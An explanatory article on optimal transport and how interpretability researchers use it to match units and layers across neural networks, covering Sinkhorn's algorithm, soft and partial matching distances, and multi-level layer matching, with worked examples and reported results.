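# Optimal transport for matching representations in neural networks

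## What optimal transport computes, and why networks need matching

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another at the least total cost. The French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781, using the example of a worker shovelling a pile of sand into a new shape. Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in 1942, with logistics in mind. Machine learning researchers began using it widely after 2013, when a fast approximate method made large problems practical. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, use it to match parts of one network to the corresponding parts of another. Some also use it to find the part of a network that plays the role of a variable in a proposed explanation of the network's behaviour.

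### Why units have no fixed order

A feedforward neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function to every coordinate of the result. The output is the layer's activation vector, and each of its coordinates is called a unit, or neuron. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers.

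Take a network with one hidden layer. Unit j has incoming weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and outgoing weights aⱼ, and the network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where σ is the activation function. Now swap units 7 and 12, moving each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together. Two terms of the sum change places and the sum stays the same for every input. This is the permutation symmetry of hidden units, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, trace to work by Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. It holds for any activation function, provided every unit in the layer uses the same one.

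In a deeper network, each hidden layer can be reordered independently. If the hidden layers have widths n₁ to n_L, at least n₁! × … × n_L! relabellings leave the network's function unchanged, which is the count *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives for a plain multilayer network. Even a single layer of 70 units has more than 10¹⁰⁰ orderings.

A unit's index carries no information about what the unit computes. Suppose two networks start from different random weights and both learn a unit that responds to vertical edges. It may be unit 7 in one network and unit 12 in the other, since nothing in training favours either index. Subtracting one network's activation vector from the other's then compares an edge detector with whichever unit has the same index.

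The symmetry is a reason to search over pairings, but not to expect that a good one exists. A reordered copy of a network computes the same function, but two networks that compute similar functions need not be reordered copies of each other. Only experiments can show how close separately trained networks come to being reordered copies.

Some activation functions add further symmetries. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. With tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric about zero, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing parameters also leaves the function unchanged. Without a nonlinearity, any invertible mixing of the hidden coordinates preserves the function, as long as the next layer undoes it. Zhao and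 colleagues find the same symmetry in the attention mechanism of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, where an invertible change to the "query" coordinates cancels against a matching change to the "key" coordinates. Matching unit by unit makes little sense there, because the architecture gives the individual coordinates no special role.

Where individual units are meaningful to some extent, we can compare them across networks without shared labels by looking at how they respond to inputs. If we run both networks on the same M inputs, the list of a unit's M activations, one per input, is its tuning curve. The term comes from neuroscience, where the classic example is a cell in a cat's visual cortex that fires for edges at a particular orientation. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) arrange a layer's responses in a matrix with one row per input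 and one column per unit, so each column is a tuning curve.

A layer's representation is its encoding of inputs as activation vectors. *Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport* (Li, Grandvalet and colleagues, 2020) treats it as an unordered set of units, each summarised by its activations on M inputs. Two layers then become two sets of unlabelled points in the same M-dimensional space, and the sets may differ in size.

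### The transport problem

The finite version of optimal transport starts with n source points and m target points. Source point i holds mass aᵢ and target point j requires mass bⱼ, and both sets of masses add up to 1. A cost matrix C has entries Cᵢⱼ, the price of moving one unit of mass from source i to target j. A transport plan, also called a coupling, is a non-negative matrix P whose entry Pᵢⱼ is the amount of mass that goes from i to j. The problem is to choose P so as to

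minimise Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ = aᵢ for every i and Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ = bⱼ for every j.

The two sets of constraints fix the plan's row sums and column sums, which are its marginals. The standard textbook, *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018), illustrates what it calls the Kantorovich problem with an operator who must ship all the raw material in n warehouses to m factories with known needs. Monge's older version required each source point to ship everything to one destination, but Kantorovich let a source split its load.

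A small example shows why that step matters. Two source points lie on a line at 0 and 2, with mass 1/2 each, and three target points lie at 0, 1 and 2, with mass 1/3 each. The cost per unit of mass is the squared distance, so the costs to the three targets are 0, 1 and 4 from the source at 0, and 4, 1 and 0 from the source at 2.

The target at 1 needs mass 1/3, and moving it there from either source costs 1 per unit, so every plan costs at least 1/3. To reach that minimum, the rest of the mass must stay in place, so the source at 0 fills the target at 0 and the source at 2 fills the target at 2. Each source has 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 left over, and together these fill the target at 1.

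| | Target at 0 | Target at 1 | Target at 2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source at 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Source at 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Column sum | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The total cost is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, and no other plan achieves it. Monge's version has no solution in either direction, because two unsplit sources cannot fill three targets and, in reverse, no group of thirds adds up to a half.

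If each source in this example went to its nearest target, the cost would be zero and the point at 1 would have no partner. The column marginal constraints force the plan to account for every target, even one that is not the nearest to any source. When the points are units, this prevents a match from looking perfect merely because one layer is large enough to contain a unit similar to each one in the other.

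When the cost is a distance raised to some power p ≥ 1, the p-th root of the minimum cost is the p-Wasserstein distance. In the example p is 2 and the distance is √(1/3), or about 0.58. The root is needed to satisfy the triangle inequality, which squared distances violate (the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but those from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2). Peyré and Cuturi prove the inequality by gluing an optimal plan from A to B to one from B to C, which gives a valid plan from A to C that routes the mass through B. The Wasserstein distance is also symmetric, and it equals zero only when the two weighted collections coincide. For tuning curves, zero means that two layers hold the same curves in the same proportions on the M inputs the researcher chose, though the layers may differ on other inputs.

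### When the best plan is a one-to-one pairing

Splitting was unavoidable above because the two sides had different sizes. When each side has n points, each with mass 1/n, there is always an optimal plan that pairs each source with exactly one target.

The case n = 2 shows why. The constraints leave a single free number t between 0 and 1. The first source sends t/2 to the first target and (1 − t)/2 to the second, and the second source does the reverse. The total cost is linear in t, so it reaches its minimum at t = 0 or t = 1, both of which give one-to-one pairings. For larger n, the valid plans form a many-sided solid called a polytope, and a linear cost always reaches its minimum at some corner. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the corners are exactly the permutation matrices scaled by 1/n.

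Searching through n! permutations is infeasible, but allowing splits makes the problem tractable because the Kantorovich problem is a linear program. According to Li and colleagues, solving it exactly takes on the order of n³ log n operations. For equal sizes and equal masses, the solution is as good as the best permutation.

More than one pairing can be optimal. If two sources sit at opposite corners of a square and two targets sit at the other corners, every source is equally far from every target, so both pairings are optimal, and so is any blend of the two. Two identical units in a layer create the same kind of tie. If two layers have the same number of units, all equally weighted, and an exact solver splits a unit's mass across several others, then several plans are tied for optimal, and the particular split should not be given much weight when interpreting the match.

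### Entropic regularisation and Sinkhorn's algorithm

For large problems researchers usually solve a modified version that is faster. Entropic regularisation adds a penalty that rewards spreading the mass out:

minimise Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ + ε Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ (log Pᵢⱼ − 1), under the same marginal constraints.

The number ε > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The modified problem has exactly one solution, and that solution has a simple form: Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) and u and v are vectors of positive numbers. Instead of nm entries there are only n + m unknowns, and Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by correcting the rows and the columns in turn:

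1. Compute K from the cost matrix and set every vⱼ to 1.
2. Set uᵢ = aᵢ / Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ for every i. The row sums of the plan are now correct.
3. Set vⱼ = bⱼ / Σᵢ Kᵢⱼ uᵢ for every j. The column sums are now correct, and the row sums have usually drifted a little.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the row sums are as close to the required masses as one wants.

In the two-source example with ε = 1, the first row of K is 1, 0.368 and 0.018, and the second row is the reverse. Each row sums to 1.386, so step 2 sets both entries of u to 0.5/1.386 = 0.361. Step 3 then gives v = (0.908, 1.256, 0.908). The source at 0 sends 0.327, 0.167 and 0.006 to the three targets. These amounts already add up to 1/2. One round is enough because the example is symmetric, but real problems take many rounds.

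The same calculation at other strengths shows what ε does to the plan.

| ε | From source 0 to target 0 | To target 1 | To target 2 | Transport cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact problem) | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.327 | 0.167 | 0.006 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.244 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 1.051 |
| very large | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1.667 |

At the bottom of the table, the costs no longer affect the plan. Each source spreads its mass over the targets in proportion to the mass each target must receive, so the plan carries no information about which points resemble each other. The algorithm depends on the costs C and on ε only through the ratio C/ε, so a value of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the costs. Multiplying every cost by ten has the same effect on the plan as dividing ε by ten.

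As ε approaches zero, the plan approaches an optimal plan of the original problem. If several plans are optimal, Peyré and Cuturi show that it approaches the most spread-out of them. For the square, that plan has 1/4 in every entry, so it doesn't pair the points however small ε becomes.

Small values also cause numerical trouble. Convergence slows, and often before the slowdown is noticeable, some entries of K become too small for the computer to store and are rounded to zero. The updates then end up dividing by zero. Working with the logarithms of u and v removes part of the trouble.

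People accept these drawbacks because the method is fast. Each round takes work proportional to nm and consists of matrix–vector products, which run well on graphics processors. The iteration dates back to 1912 and is named after Richard Sinkhorn, who proved its convergence in 1964. Marco Cuturi's 2013 paper brought it into machine learning.

Regularisation blurs the transport plan, which is a drawback when matching units. Every entry of a regularised plan is positive, so even when a layer is matched with itself, the plan assigns some mass to the wrong units. Li and colleagues worried that this smoothing would obscure permutations, so they chose a variant that still uses Sinkhorn steps but converges to the exact solution.

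Their experiments also give a rough idea of how much the plan matters. They fine-tuned an image classifier on five new tasks while penalising it for drifting from its original representation, and measured the drift with three different plans. Average accuracy was 84.67% with the optimal plan, 84.02% with a plan that matched each unit to its own original index, and 83.21% with the uniform plan, which is the large-ε limit. Matching by index probably came close to the optimal plan because a fine-tuned network starts as a copy of its reference, so units with the same index tend to correspond. Two networks with separate random initialisations have no such shared order.

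### Letting points go unmatched

The marginal constraints can force bad matches as well as good ones. If one layer contains a unit with no counterpart in the other, ordinary transport must still send its mass somewhere, which may disturb the matches of neighbouring units.

Unbalanced transport replaces the hard constraints with a price for missing them:

minimise Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ + τ₁ D(row sums of P, a) + τ₂ D(column sums of P, b).

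Here D measures the mismatch between the masses the plan moves and the masses the researcher specified. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. When τ₁ and τ₂ are very large, this reduces to the original problem, provided the two total masses are equal. When D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Sinkhorn's algorithm changes only in that the update for u is raised to the power τ₁/(τ₁ + ε) and the update for v to the power τ₂/(τ₂ + ε).

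Researchers can also relax only one marginal. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) matches a handful of variables from a hypothesised causal model to many candidate places in a network, most of them irrelevant. It keeps the marginal on the variables exact, so every variable is matched, and relaxes the marginal on the candidates, so an irrelevant place can receive almost no mass.

In the two-source example, if the source masses are kept exact, the target masses are relaxed with a Kullback–Leibler penalty of weight τ, and there is no entropic term, the middle target receives mass e^(−1/τ) / (2 + e^(−1/τ)). This is close to 1/3 when τ is very large, about 0.155 at τ = 1, and about 0.009 at τ = 1/4, and it stays above zero for every positive τ. A total variation penalty, which is proportional to the absolute mismatch, produces an abrupt change instead. Each unit of mass moved away from the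 middle target reduces the transport term by 1, but creates a unit of shortage there and a unit of surplus elsewhere. The middle target therefore keeps its full third if the weight per unit of mismatch is above 1/2, and receives nothing if the weight is below 1/2.

Partial transport instead turns the required masses into upper limits, so a source may send less than it holds and a target may receive less than its specified mass. With only this change, moving nothing would minimise the transport cost. To prevent this, *Learning Partial Graph Matching via Optimal Partial Transport* (2024) distinguishes between fixing the total mass moved in advance and penalising unmoved mass so that the optimisation determines the total. In the example, moving a total mass of 2/3 has zero transport cost and leaves the middle target empty, while moving any further mass adds a transport cost of 1 per unit.

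Either relaxation adds a parameter that someone has to set. A unit left unmatched at one value of that parameter might be matched at a higher value.

### Points, masses and cost

Anyone who applies this machinery to a network has to make three choices before the solver runs, and the mathematics settles none of them.

The first is what the points are. Given a single matrix of activations, one can transport its columns, which are units, or its rows, which are inputs. Most machine learning applications transport examples, and Li and colleagues stress that transporting units is a radically different problem because the number of units becomes the sample size and the number of inputs becomes the dimension of the space. The points can also be whole layers. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) simultaneously matches units within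 each pair of layers and layers with layers. In *PLOT*, the points are records of how the output changes when one overwrites an internal value with the value it took on another input, an operation called an interchange intervention.

The second choice is how much mass each point gets. Usually every point in a set gets an equal share, which makes the comparison sensitive to how many copies of a unit each network has. Suppose one layer has two units with tuning curves p and q, and another has three units with tuning curves p, p and q. Both layers contain the same two kinds of unit, but the first has mass 1/2 at p and the second has 2/3. Mass 1/6 therefore has to travel from q to p, and the distance between the layers is not zero. Whether this sensitivity is desirable depends on what the researcher wants to know.

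The third is what the cost measures, and Peyré and Cuturi stress that success in machine learning depends heavily on it. For tuning curves, the common candidates are squared Euclidean distance and correlation distance (one minus the correlation), which differ in how they handle the extra symmetries described earlier. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its tuning curve but leaves the network's function unchanged. Squared distance counts the two curves as different, while correlation distance does not. Flipping the signs of a tanh unit's bias and its incoming and outgoing weights also preserves the network's function, but the original and flipped tuning curves have a correlation of −1, so even correlation distance places them as far apart as possible. Whatever the cost, the solver returns a minimum-cost plan even for two layers that have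 nothing in common.

All of these costs also assume that source and target points share a coordinate system. Tuning curves share one when both networks receive the same inputs. When there is no shared coordinate system, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares the distances among the source points with the distances among the target points.

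## Matching neurons and layers by their responses

The most direct use of transport on neural networks matches the units of two layers by their tuning curves. Khosla and Williams give every unit in a layer the same mass and use the squared Euclidean distance between tuning curves as the cost. If layer X has n units with curves x₁ to xₙ and layer Y has m units with curves y₁ to yₘ, their soft matching distance is

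d(X, Y) = √( min_P Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² ),

where the minimum runs over all transport plans whose rows each sum to 1/n and whose columns each sum to 1/m. This is the 2-Wasserstein distance between two clouds of tuning curves, so it inherits the triangle inequality. The word "soft" refers to the splitting of mass among several partners when the widths differ.

They also define a score that is easier to read. Shift every tuning curve to have mean zero and scale it to unit length. The product xᵢ·yⱼ is then the Pearson correlation between the two units, and the soft matching score is

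s(X, Y) = max_P Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ xᵢ·yⱼ.

The plan that minimises the total squared distance also maximises the total correlation. The squared distance expands to ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖yⱼ‖² − 2xᵢ·yⱼ. The marginals fix how much weight each unit carries, so the first two terms have the same total under every valid plan, and only the correlations depend on the plan. For curves of unit length, d² = 2(1 − s), so a score s of 0.5 corresponds to a distance d of 1, and a score of 0 to a distance of about 1.41.

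When the layers have equal width, s is the average correlation between partners. It can be negative, although Khosla and Williams describe it as lying between zero and one. For example, two one-unit layers with opposite curves score −1. In wide layers, the usual problem is that even unrelated layers score above zero, because the solver picks the best of very many pairings.

### Measures that ignore rotations

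The popular measures of similarity between networks mostly do not depend on single units. Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible:

min_Q ‖X − YQ‖_F, over all orthogonal matrices Q,

where X and Y are now the activation matrices and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, needs no fitting. For centred activations it equals ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F). Rotating Y changes neither quantity. Reordering the units is a special case of rotating and reflecting, so both measures ignore the order of units, as a matching does, and a great deal else besides.

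Suppose layer X has two units with uncorrelated tuning curves p and q, each with mean zero and unit length. Layer Y has the units (p + q)/√2 and (q − p)/√2, which are X's coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. The Procrustes distance between the layers is therefore 0 and their CKA is 1, and any linear readout of X has an equivalent on Y. But no unit in Y has the tuning curve p or q. The best one-to-one pairing matches p with the first unit of Y and q with the second, and the correlation within each pair is only 0.71.

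Khosla and Williams show the same thing on a real network, the image classifier AlexNet. Many of the 64 filters in its first layer visibly detect edges. After a random rotation of the 64 coordinates, the edge detectors mostly disappear, but the original and rotated layers are still equivalent under CKA and Procrustes distance.

A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which undermines the common defence of rotation invariance that the next layer can undo any mixing of the coordinates. Whether separately trained networks end up with similar axes is an empirical question. Khosla and Williams tested it by drawing a random rotation Q and applying a fraction of it, Q^α, to one of two networks, with α running from 0 (the original units) to 1 (a random basis). If the axes were arbitrary, rotating them should not change the soft matching score.

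They compared two copies of ResNet20, a convolutional network, trained from different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also compared ResNet20 with another architecture, VGG16, and compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. In each comparison the score was highest at α = 0 and declined gradually as the rotation grew. For the two ResNet20 copies, this held in both early and late layers. The units of these networks therefore correspond better than randomly chosen directions do, though far from perfectly. Some of the decline may occur because rotation also changes the shape of the tuning curves, since ReLU units output zero on many inputs and rotated coordinates seldom do.

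Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, ask the same question about brains, where many analyses also discard the tuning of single neurons. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks develop class-selective units, much as brains have neurons that respond selectively to faces, places or food. The biological importance of these categories might explain the selectivity in brains, but faces and food have no such importance for artificial networks. The paper proposes that certain axes help task performance once a nonlinearity has broken the rotational symmetry, and tests this by training CIFAR-10 classifiers towards or away from the axes of a reference network.

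### Which measures separate model families

If single units carry information that rotation-invariant measures discard, soft matching might be better at telling different kinds of network apart. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, using 35 vision models trained on the ImageNet-1k photographs. They sorted the models into families by architecture and by whether training used labels, and computed the similarity of every pair under seven measures. They scored how well each measure separates the families with d′, the difference between the average within-family and between-family similarities, divided by a pooled standard deviation.

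| Measure | What it leaves out of account | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Rotations; it compares the dissimilarities between pairs of inputs | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Rotations and overall scale | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | The order of the units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotations and reflections | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | Any linear map that helps prediction | 2.09 |
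| PWCCA (a canonical correlation method) | Invertible linear maps | 1.55 |
| SVCCA (a canonical correlation method) | Invertible linear maps, after dropping minor directions | 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit an explicit map from one network to the other, separation falls as the map becomes more flexible, from soft matching to Procrustes to linear predictivity. Wu and colleagues stress this pattern and found a similar one for regions of the human visual cortex. Yet RSA and CKA are invariant to rotations and still separate the model families best, so telling these families apart does not require comparing single units. Combining all the measures with a method from genomics gave a d′ of 12.42, which suggests that each captures information the others miss.

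The family labels record how people built the models. A measure that separates the families well is sensitive to effects of architecture and training that may not matter to what the models compute. Someone looking for a computation that convolutional networks and transformers share might prefer a measure with a lower d′.

Khosla and Williams compared four ImageNet classifiers with fMRI recordings from people looking at photographs. Linear predictivity gave similar scores to all combinations of model and brain region. Soft matching gave higher scores to convolutional networks than to transformers as models of the ventral visual stream, which supports object recognition. It also showed that every classifier fit that stream better than the dorsal and lateral ones. They note that these results agree with intuition. That is some evidence for soft matching, but a measure can also produce an expected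 result for the wrong reason.

### Nearest-partner matching

A much simpler method matches each unit of X to whichever unit of Y correlates with it most, and averages the results:

s_near(X → Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢ·yⱼ.

When each unit of X is matched to its nearest partner in Y, several units may share a partner, and some units of Y may have none. This is known as semi-matching. Khosla and Williams give an example of how it misleads. Networks X and Y have three units each, and no unit of X correlates with any unit of Y. A third network, Z, has six units, including an exact copy of every unit in X and Y. Matching X to Y gives a score of 0, but matching either X or Y to Z gives a score of 1. Read as degrees of similarity, these scores would mean that X and Y are both the same as Z but have nothing in common with each other.

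Soft matching gives X and Z a score of 0.5. Each unit of X holds mass 1/3, but its copy in Z can receive only 1/6. The other half of the unit's mass must go to the copies of Y's units, where the correlation is zero. The distance is 1.41 between X and Y and 1 from each of them to Z, which satisfies the triangle inequality.

Forbidding shared partners does not fix the problem, because Z has enough units to give each of X's units its own match, and the score stays at 1. Searching from Z to X does reveal the problem, because three of Z's six units have no match in X and the nearest-partner score is 0.5.

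Nearest-partner matching correctly tests whether one layer contains a counterpart for everything in another, a narrower question than whether the two layers are similar. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses it for layers of different sizes, choosing the partners on one set of inputs and measuring the correlations on another. The paper mainly studies superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has units, and which can make match scores too low. A high score in one direction is little evidence of similarity without the score in the other direction.

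### When a unit has no counterpart

Soft matching forces every unit to take part, which is a problem when some units have no counterpart. Suppose the units of one layer lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and those of the other lie at 1, 2 and 3, with squared distance as the cost. Matching the units at 1 and 2 to their exact counterparts leaves the unit at 0 to pair with the unit at 3, for a total cost of 9. Pairing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 has a total cost of only 3, so this is the optimal balanced plan. It contains neither exact match and doesn't show which unit in each layer lacks a counterpart.

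This happens because squaring makes one long move count more than several short ones that cover the same distance. With unsquared distances, both plans total 3.

Correlation distance has an upper limit, so such shifts are rarer but still possible. If neighbouring units in the example correlate at 0.8 and the two end units are uncorrelated, the shift has a total distance of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 1 for keeping the exact matches and one unrelated pair, so the exact matches are lost again. If neighbours correlate at 0.6, the shift has a total distance of 1.2 and the exact matches are kept. Layers whose units form a smooth series, such as edge detectors at closely spaced angles, are probably the most prone to these shifts.

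Partial transport can leave some units unmatched. Suppose one network has units at 0, 1 and 2, another has units at 1, 2 and 3, and all units have equal mass. A plan that moves only two thirds of the mass can match 1 with 1 and 2 with 2 at zero cost, leaving 0 and 3 unmatched. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) apply this to tuning curves in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*. They fix the fraction f of the mass to be moved in advance and use cosine distance as the cost, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two curves.

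The partial distance no longer obeys the triangle inequality, as networks X, Y and Z from the earlier example show. With f = 1/2, all three units of X can send mass 1/6 to their copies in Z, so the distance from X to Z is 0. The distance from Y to Z is also 0, yet X and Y are unrelated. It is therefore possible again to infer wrongly that X and Y are similar because both match Z, an error that soft matching ruled out.

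The method also requires choosing f. Kapoor and colleagues solve the problem for a grid of values, plot the cost against the fraction left unmatched, and choose the point where the curve bends most sharply. This works perfectly in the three-unit example, where the cost is zero up to f = 2/3. Beyond that, matching more mass requires part of the whole shift, at a cost of 3 per unit of mass. Costs in real layers rise more smoothly, so the location of the bend depends more on convention.

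They tried the heuristic on two simulated populations of 120 and 190 units. The first 100 units of each carried a shared signal and the others were noise. The bend fell at f ≈ 0.47, and the resulting plan discarded the noise units. This value is a little cautious, because each unit in the larger population can receive 1/190 of the total mass, so the 100 true pairs could carry 100/190, or about 0.53. The unequal masses also make individual rows harder to interpret. A signal unit in the smaller population holds 1/120 of the total mass and can send its perfect partner only 1/190, or 63% of what it holds. A row with a third of its mass unsent may therefore belong to a unit with an excellent match.

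A second simulation compared partial and standard soft matching. The reference population had 100 units. Candidate A contained all 100 of them plus 60 noise units, and candidate B had 100 units, 80 of which matched the reference. Partial matching scored A at 0.715 and B at 0.645, which Kapoor and colleagues count as the correct order because A shares more units with the reference. Standard soft matching ranked B higher, scoring A at 0.339 and B at 0.415.

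Whether standard or partial matching is better depends on the question. Standard matching measures how much of both layers corresponds, and by that measure B is closer. The true pairs can carry 62.5% of the mass for A (100 of 160 units) and 80% for B, and the two standard scores have almost the same ratio. The partial score makes more sense for recordings with many dead channels. In an artificial network, however, the extra 60 units might be doing something, and a researcher may not want to discard them. A partial score is also hard to interpret without f, because a small enough f gives a high score to any two layers that share a single unit.

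In fMRI data from two people viewing the same photographs, both the alignment score and the average reliability of the remaining voxels (the small volumes of brain that a scanner measures) rose as f fell. The higher alignment score is expected because the optimal plan drops the worst matches first, but the rise in reliability is informative because the method had no access to the repeated measurements that define reliability.

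Kapoor and colleagues also ranked the convolutional kernels of two ResNet-18 image classifiers, trained from different random starts, by how well they match. They produced a reference ranking by removing each kernel in turn and solving the whole matching problem again, which takes on the order of n⁴ log n operations for n units, compared with about n³ log n for partial matching. Removing the kernels that partial matching ranked lowest improved alignment almost exactly as much as using the reference ranking, while ranking by the correlations in an ordinary soft matching did poorly. The images that most strongly excite a unit were similar for well-matched units in the two networks and different for unmatched ones. This check is partly independent of the matching because it uses the images that excite a unit most, rather than the unit's average behavior over the probe images.

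### Matching layers as well as units

All of these methods compare one layer with one other layer. To compare whole networks, researchers usually score every layer of one against every layer of the other and keep the best partner for each. Like nearest-partner matching of units, this greedy matching can give several layers the same partner and leave others with none, and the result depends on which network comes first.

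In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla solve a transport problem over layers in addition to the one over units. Let the first network have L layers and the second M.

1. For every pair of layers ℓ and m, the inner problem finds the soft matching of their units under correlation distance. It yields a unit plan Q_ℓm and a minimum cost C_ℓm.
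2. The outer problem treats whole layers as points, with C_ℓm as the cost, mass 1/L on each layer of the first network and 1/M on each layer of the second. It yields a layer plan P.
3. The two plans together predict the activations of each layer in the first network from the second: X̂_ℓ = L Σₘ P_ℓm Yₘ Q_ℓmᵀ.

The score is the average correlation between predicted and actual tuning curves on the 20% of inputs held back from the matching. When a two-layer network is matched to a three-layer one, the outer problem has the same marginals as the previous section's example with two sources and three targets. If matching by depth has the lowest cost, the shallow network's first layer sends two thirds of its mass to the deeper network's first layer, its second layer sends two thirds to the last layer, and both send the remaining third to the middle layer.

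The language model experiments used 2,552 prompts and averaged the activations over the tokens of each prompt. The table shows results for six pairs of models from the Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 families. "Shuffled layers" randomly permutes the rows of P, so each layer gets another layer's weighted mix of partners, while the unit plans stay optimal. "Single best" keeps only the largest entry in each row of P.

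| Pair | Multi-level | Shuffled layers | Single best | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.505 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.467 | 0.477 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.511 |
| Qwen 0.5B and Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.498 | 0.524 |
| Llama 1B and Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.345 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3B and Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.338 | 0.346 |

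Multi-level matching performs best in every row of the table, which Shah and Khosla attribute to its global consistency and its ability to spread a layer over several partners. Surprisingly, the randomly reassigned layers in the shuffled column outperform greedy matching in four of the six pairs, even though greedy matching picks the best single partner it can find.

### Does averaging explain the gain?

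A likely reason is that a shuffled plan still blends several layers, while greedy matching uses one. Averaging several imperfect predictions usually gives a better one, because their errors partly cancel. If K predictions each correlate with the target at ρ and with one another at r, and all have the same variance, their average correlates with the target at

ρ √( K / (1 + (K − 1) r) ).

For the first pair in the table, greedy matching reaches 0.505. If two layers each reached that score and their predictions correlated at 0.64, together they would reach 0.558, which is the multi-level score. This could happen even if the network had not spread a feature across the two layers, since they might hold two noisy versions of the same thing.

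The single-best column also suggests that the plan's advantage over greedy matching depends on averaging layers. It uses the layers that the plan P weights most heavily, without blending them, and scores below greedy matching in all six pairs. Choosing the right layers to average also helps, since the multi-level plan beats the shuffled one in every case, by between 0.009 and 0.048. A decisive control would let the greedy method average its best two or three layers.

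Every subject in the brain data has the same seven visual regions, so the optimal layer plan is one-to-one and does not average across regions. Without this averaging, multi-level matching scored between 0.197 and 0.244 on six pairs of subjects. Greedy matching equalled it in one pair and beat it by 0.001 to 0.003 in the other five. Shuffling the regions cut the scores to between 0.109 and 0.135, so which regions are matched matters far more than which layers are matched in these language models.

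Shah and Khosla also compared vision transformers from two families trained without labels, DINOv2 and ViT-MAE. Multi-level matching beat greedy matching in five of ten pairs and lost in the other five. For DINOv2 Small and ViT-MAE Base, it again matched layers one to one, without averaging, and scored 0.289 against 0.301 for greedy matching. Its worst result was 0.149 against 0.417, for ViT-MAE Base and ViT-MAE Huge. The deeper model probably has layers that resemble nothing in the shallower one, and the marginals force the matching to include them in the blend anyway, as happens with individual units that have no counterpart.

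### What the layer plans look like

The transport plans are stronger evidence for multi-level matching than the scores are. Early layers tend to match early layers and late layers tend to match late ones, even though the method doesn't use depth. Shah and Khosla measure this as one minus the average distance of the transported mass from the diagonal, with depth scaled to run from 0 to 1. Randomly ordered balanced plans should score about 0.65. The six language-model pairs score between 0.83 and 0.96, so the ordering is not a by-product of the marginals. Greedy matching scores between 0.59 and 0.93.

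The transport plans for the brain match every region to the same region in the other subject, a perfect score of 1.00. Greedy matching scores between 0.93 and 0.98, so its maps are closer to the expected anatomy than their description as lacking structure suggests. Ignoring regions and matching all voxels in one large problem gave held-out scores of only 0.158 to 0.184, presumably because the larger problem has more freedom to fit noise.

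They also added a third level, which matches checkpoints saved during training. They tested it on two runs of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, with 154 checkpoints each. The transport plan was roughly diagonal, while the greedy version showed no clear order.

The language-model scores are low for another reason. Most of the information is evidently present in both models, but not in matching units. Linear predictivity, which can combine all the units of one layer to predict each unit of another, reached between 0.69 and 0.85 on the same six pairs. This mismatch between units is expected in a transformer's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, because earlier work cited by Shah and Khosla indicates that it has no preferred axes. On the brain data, the two methods scored about the same.

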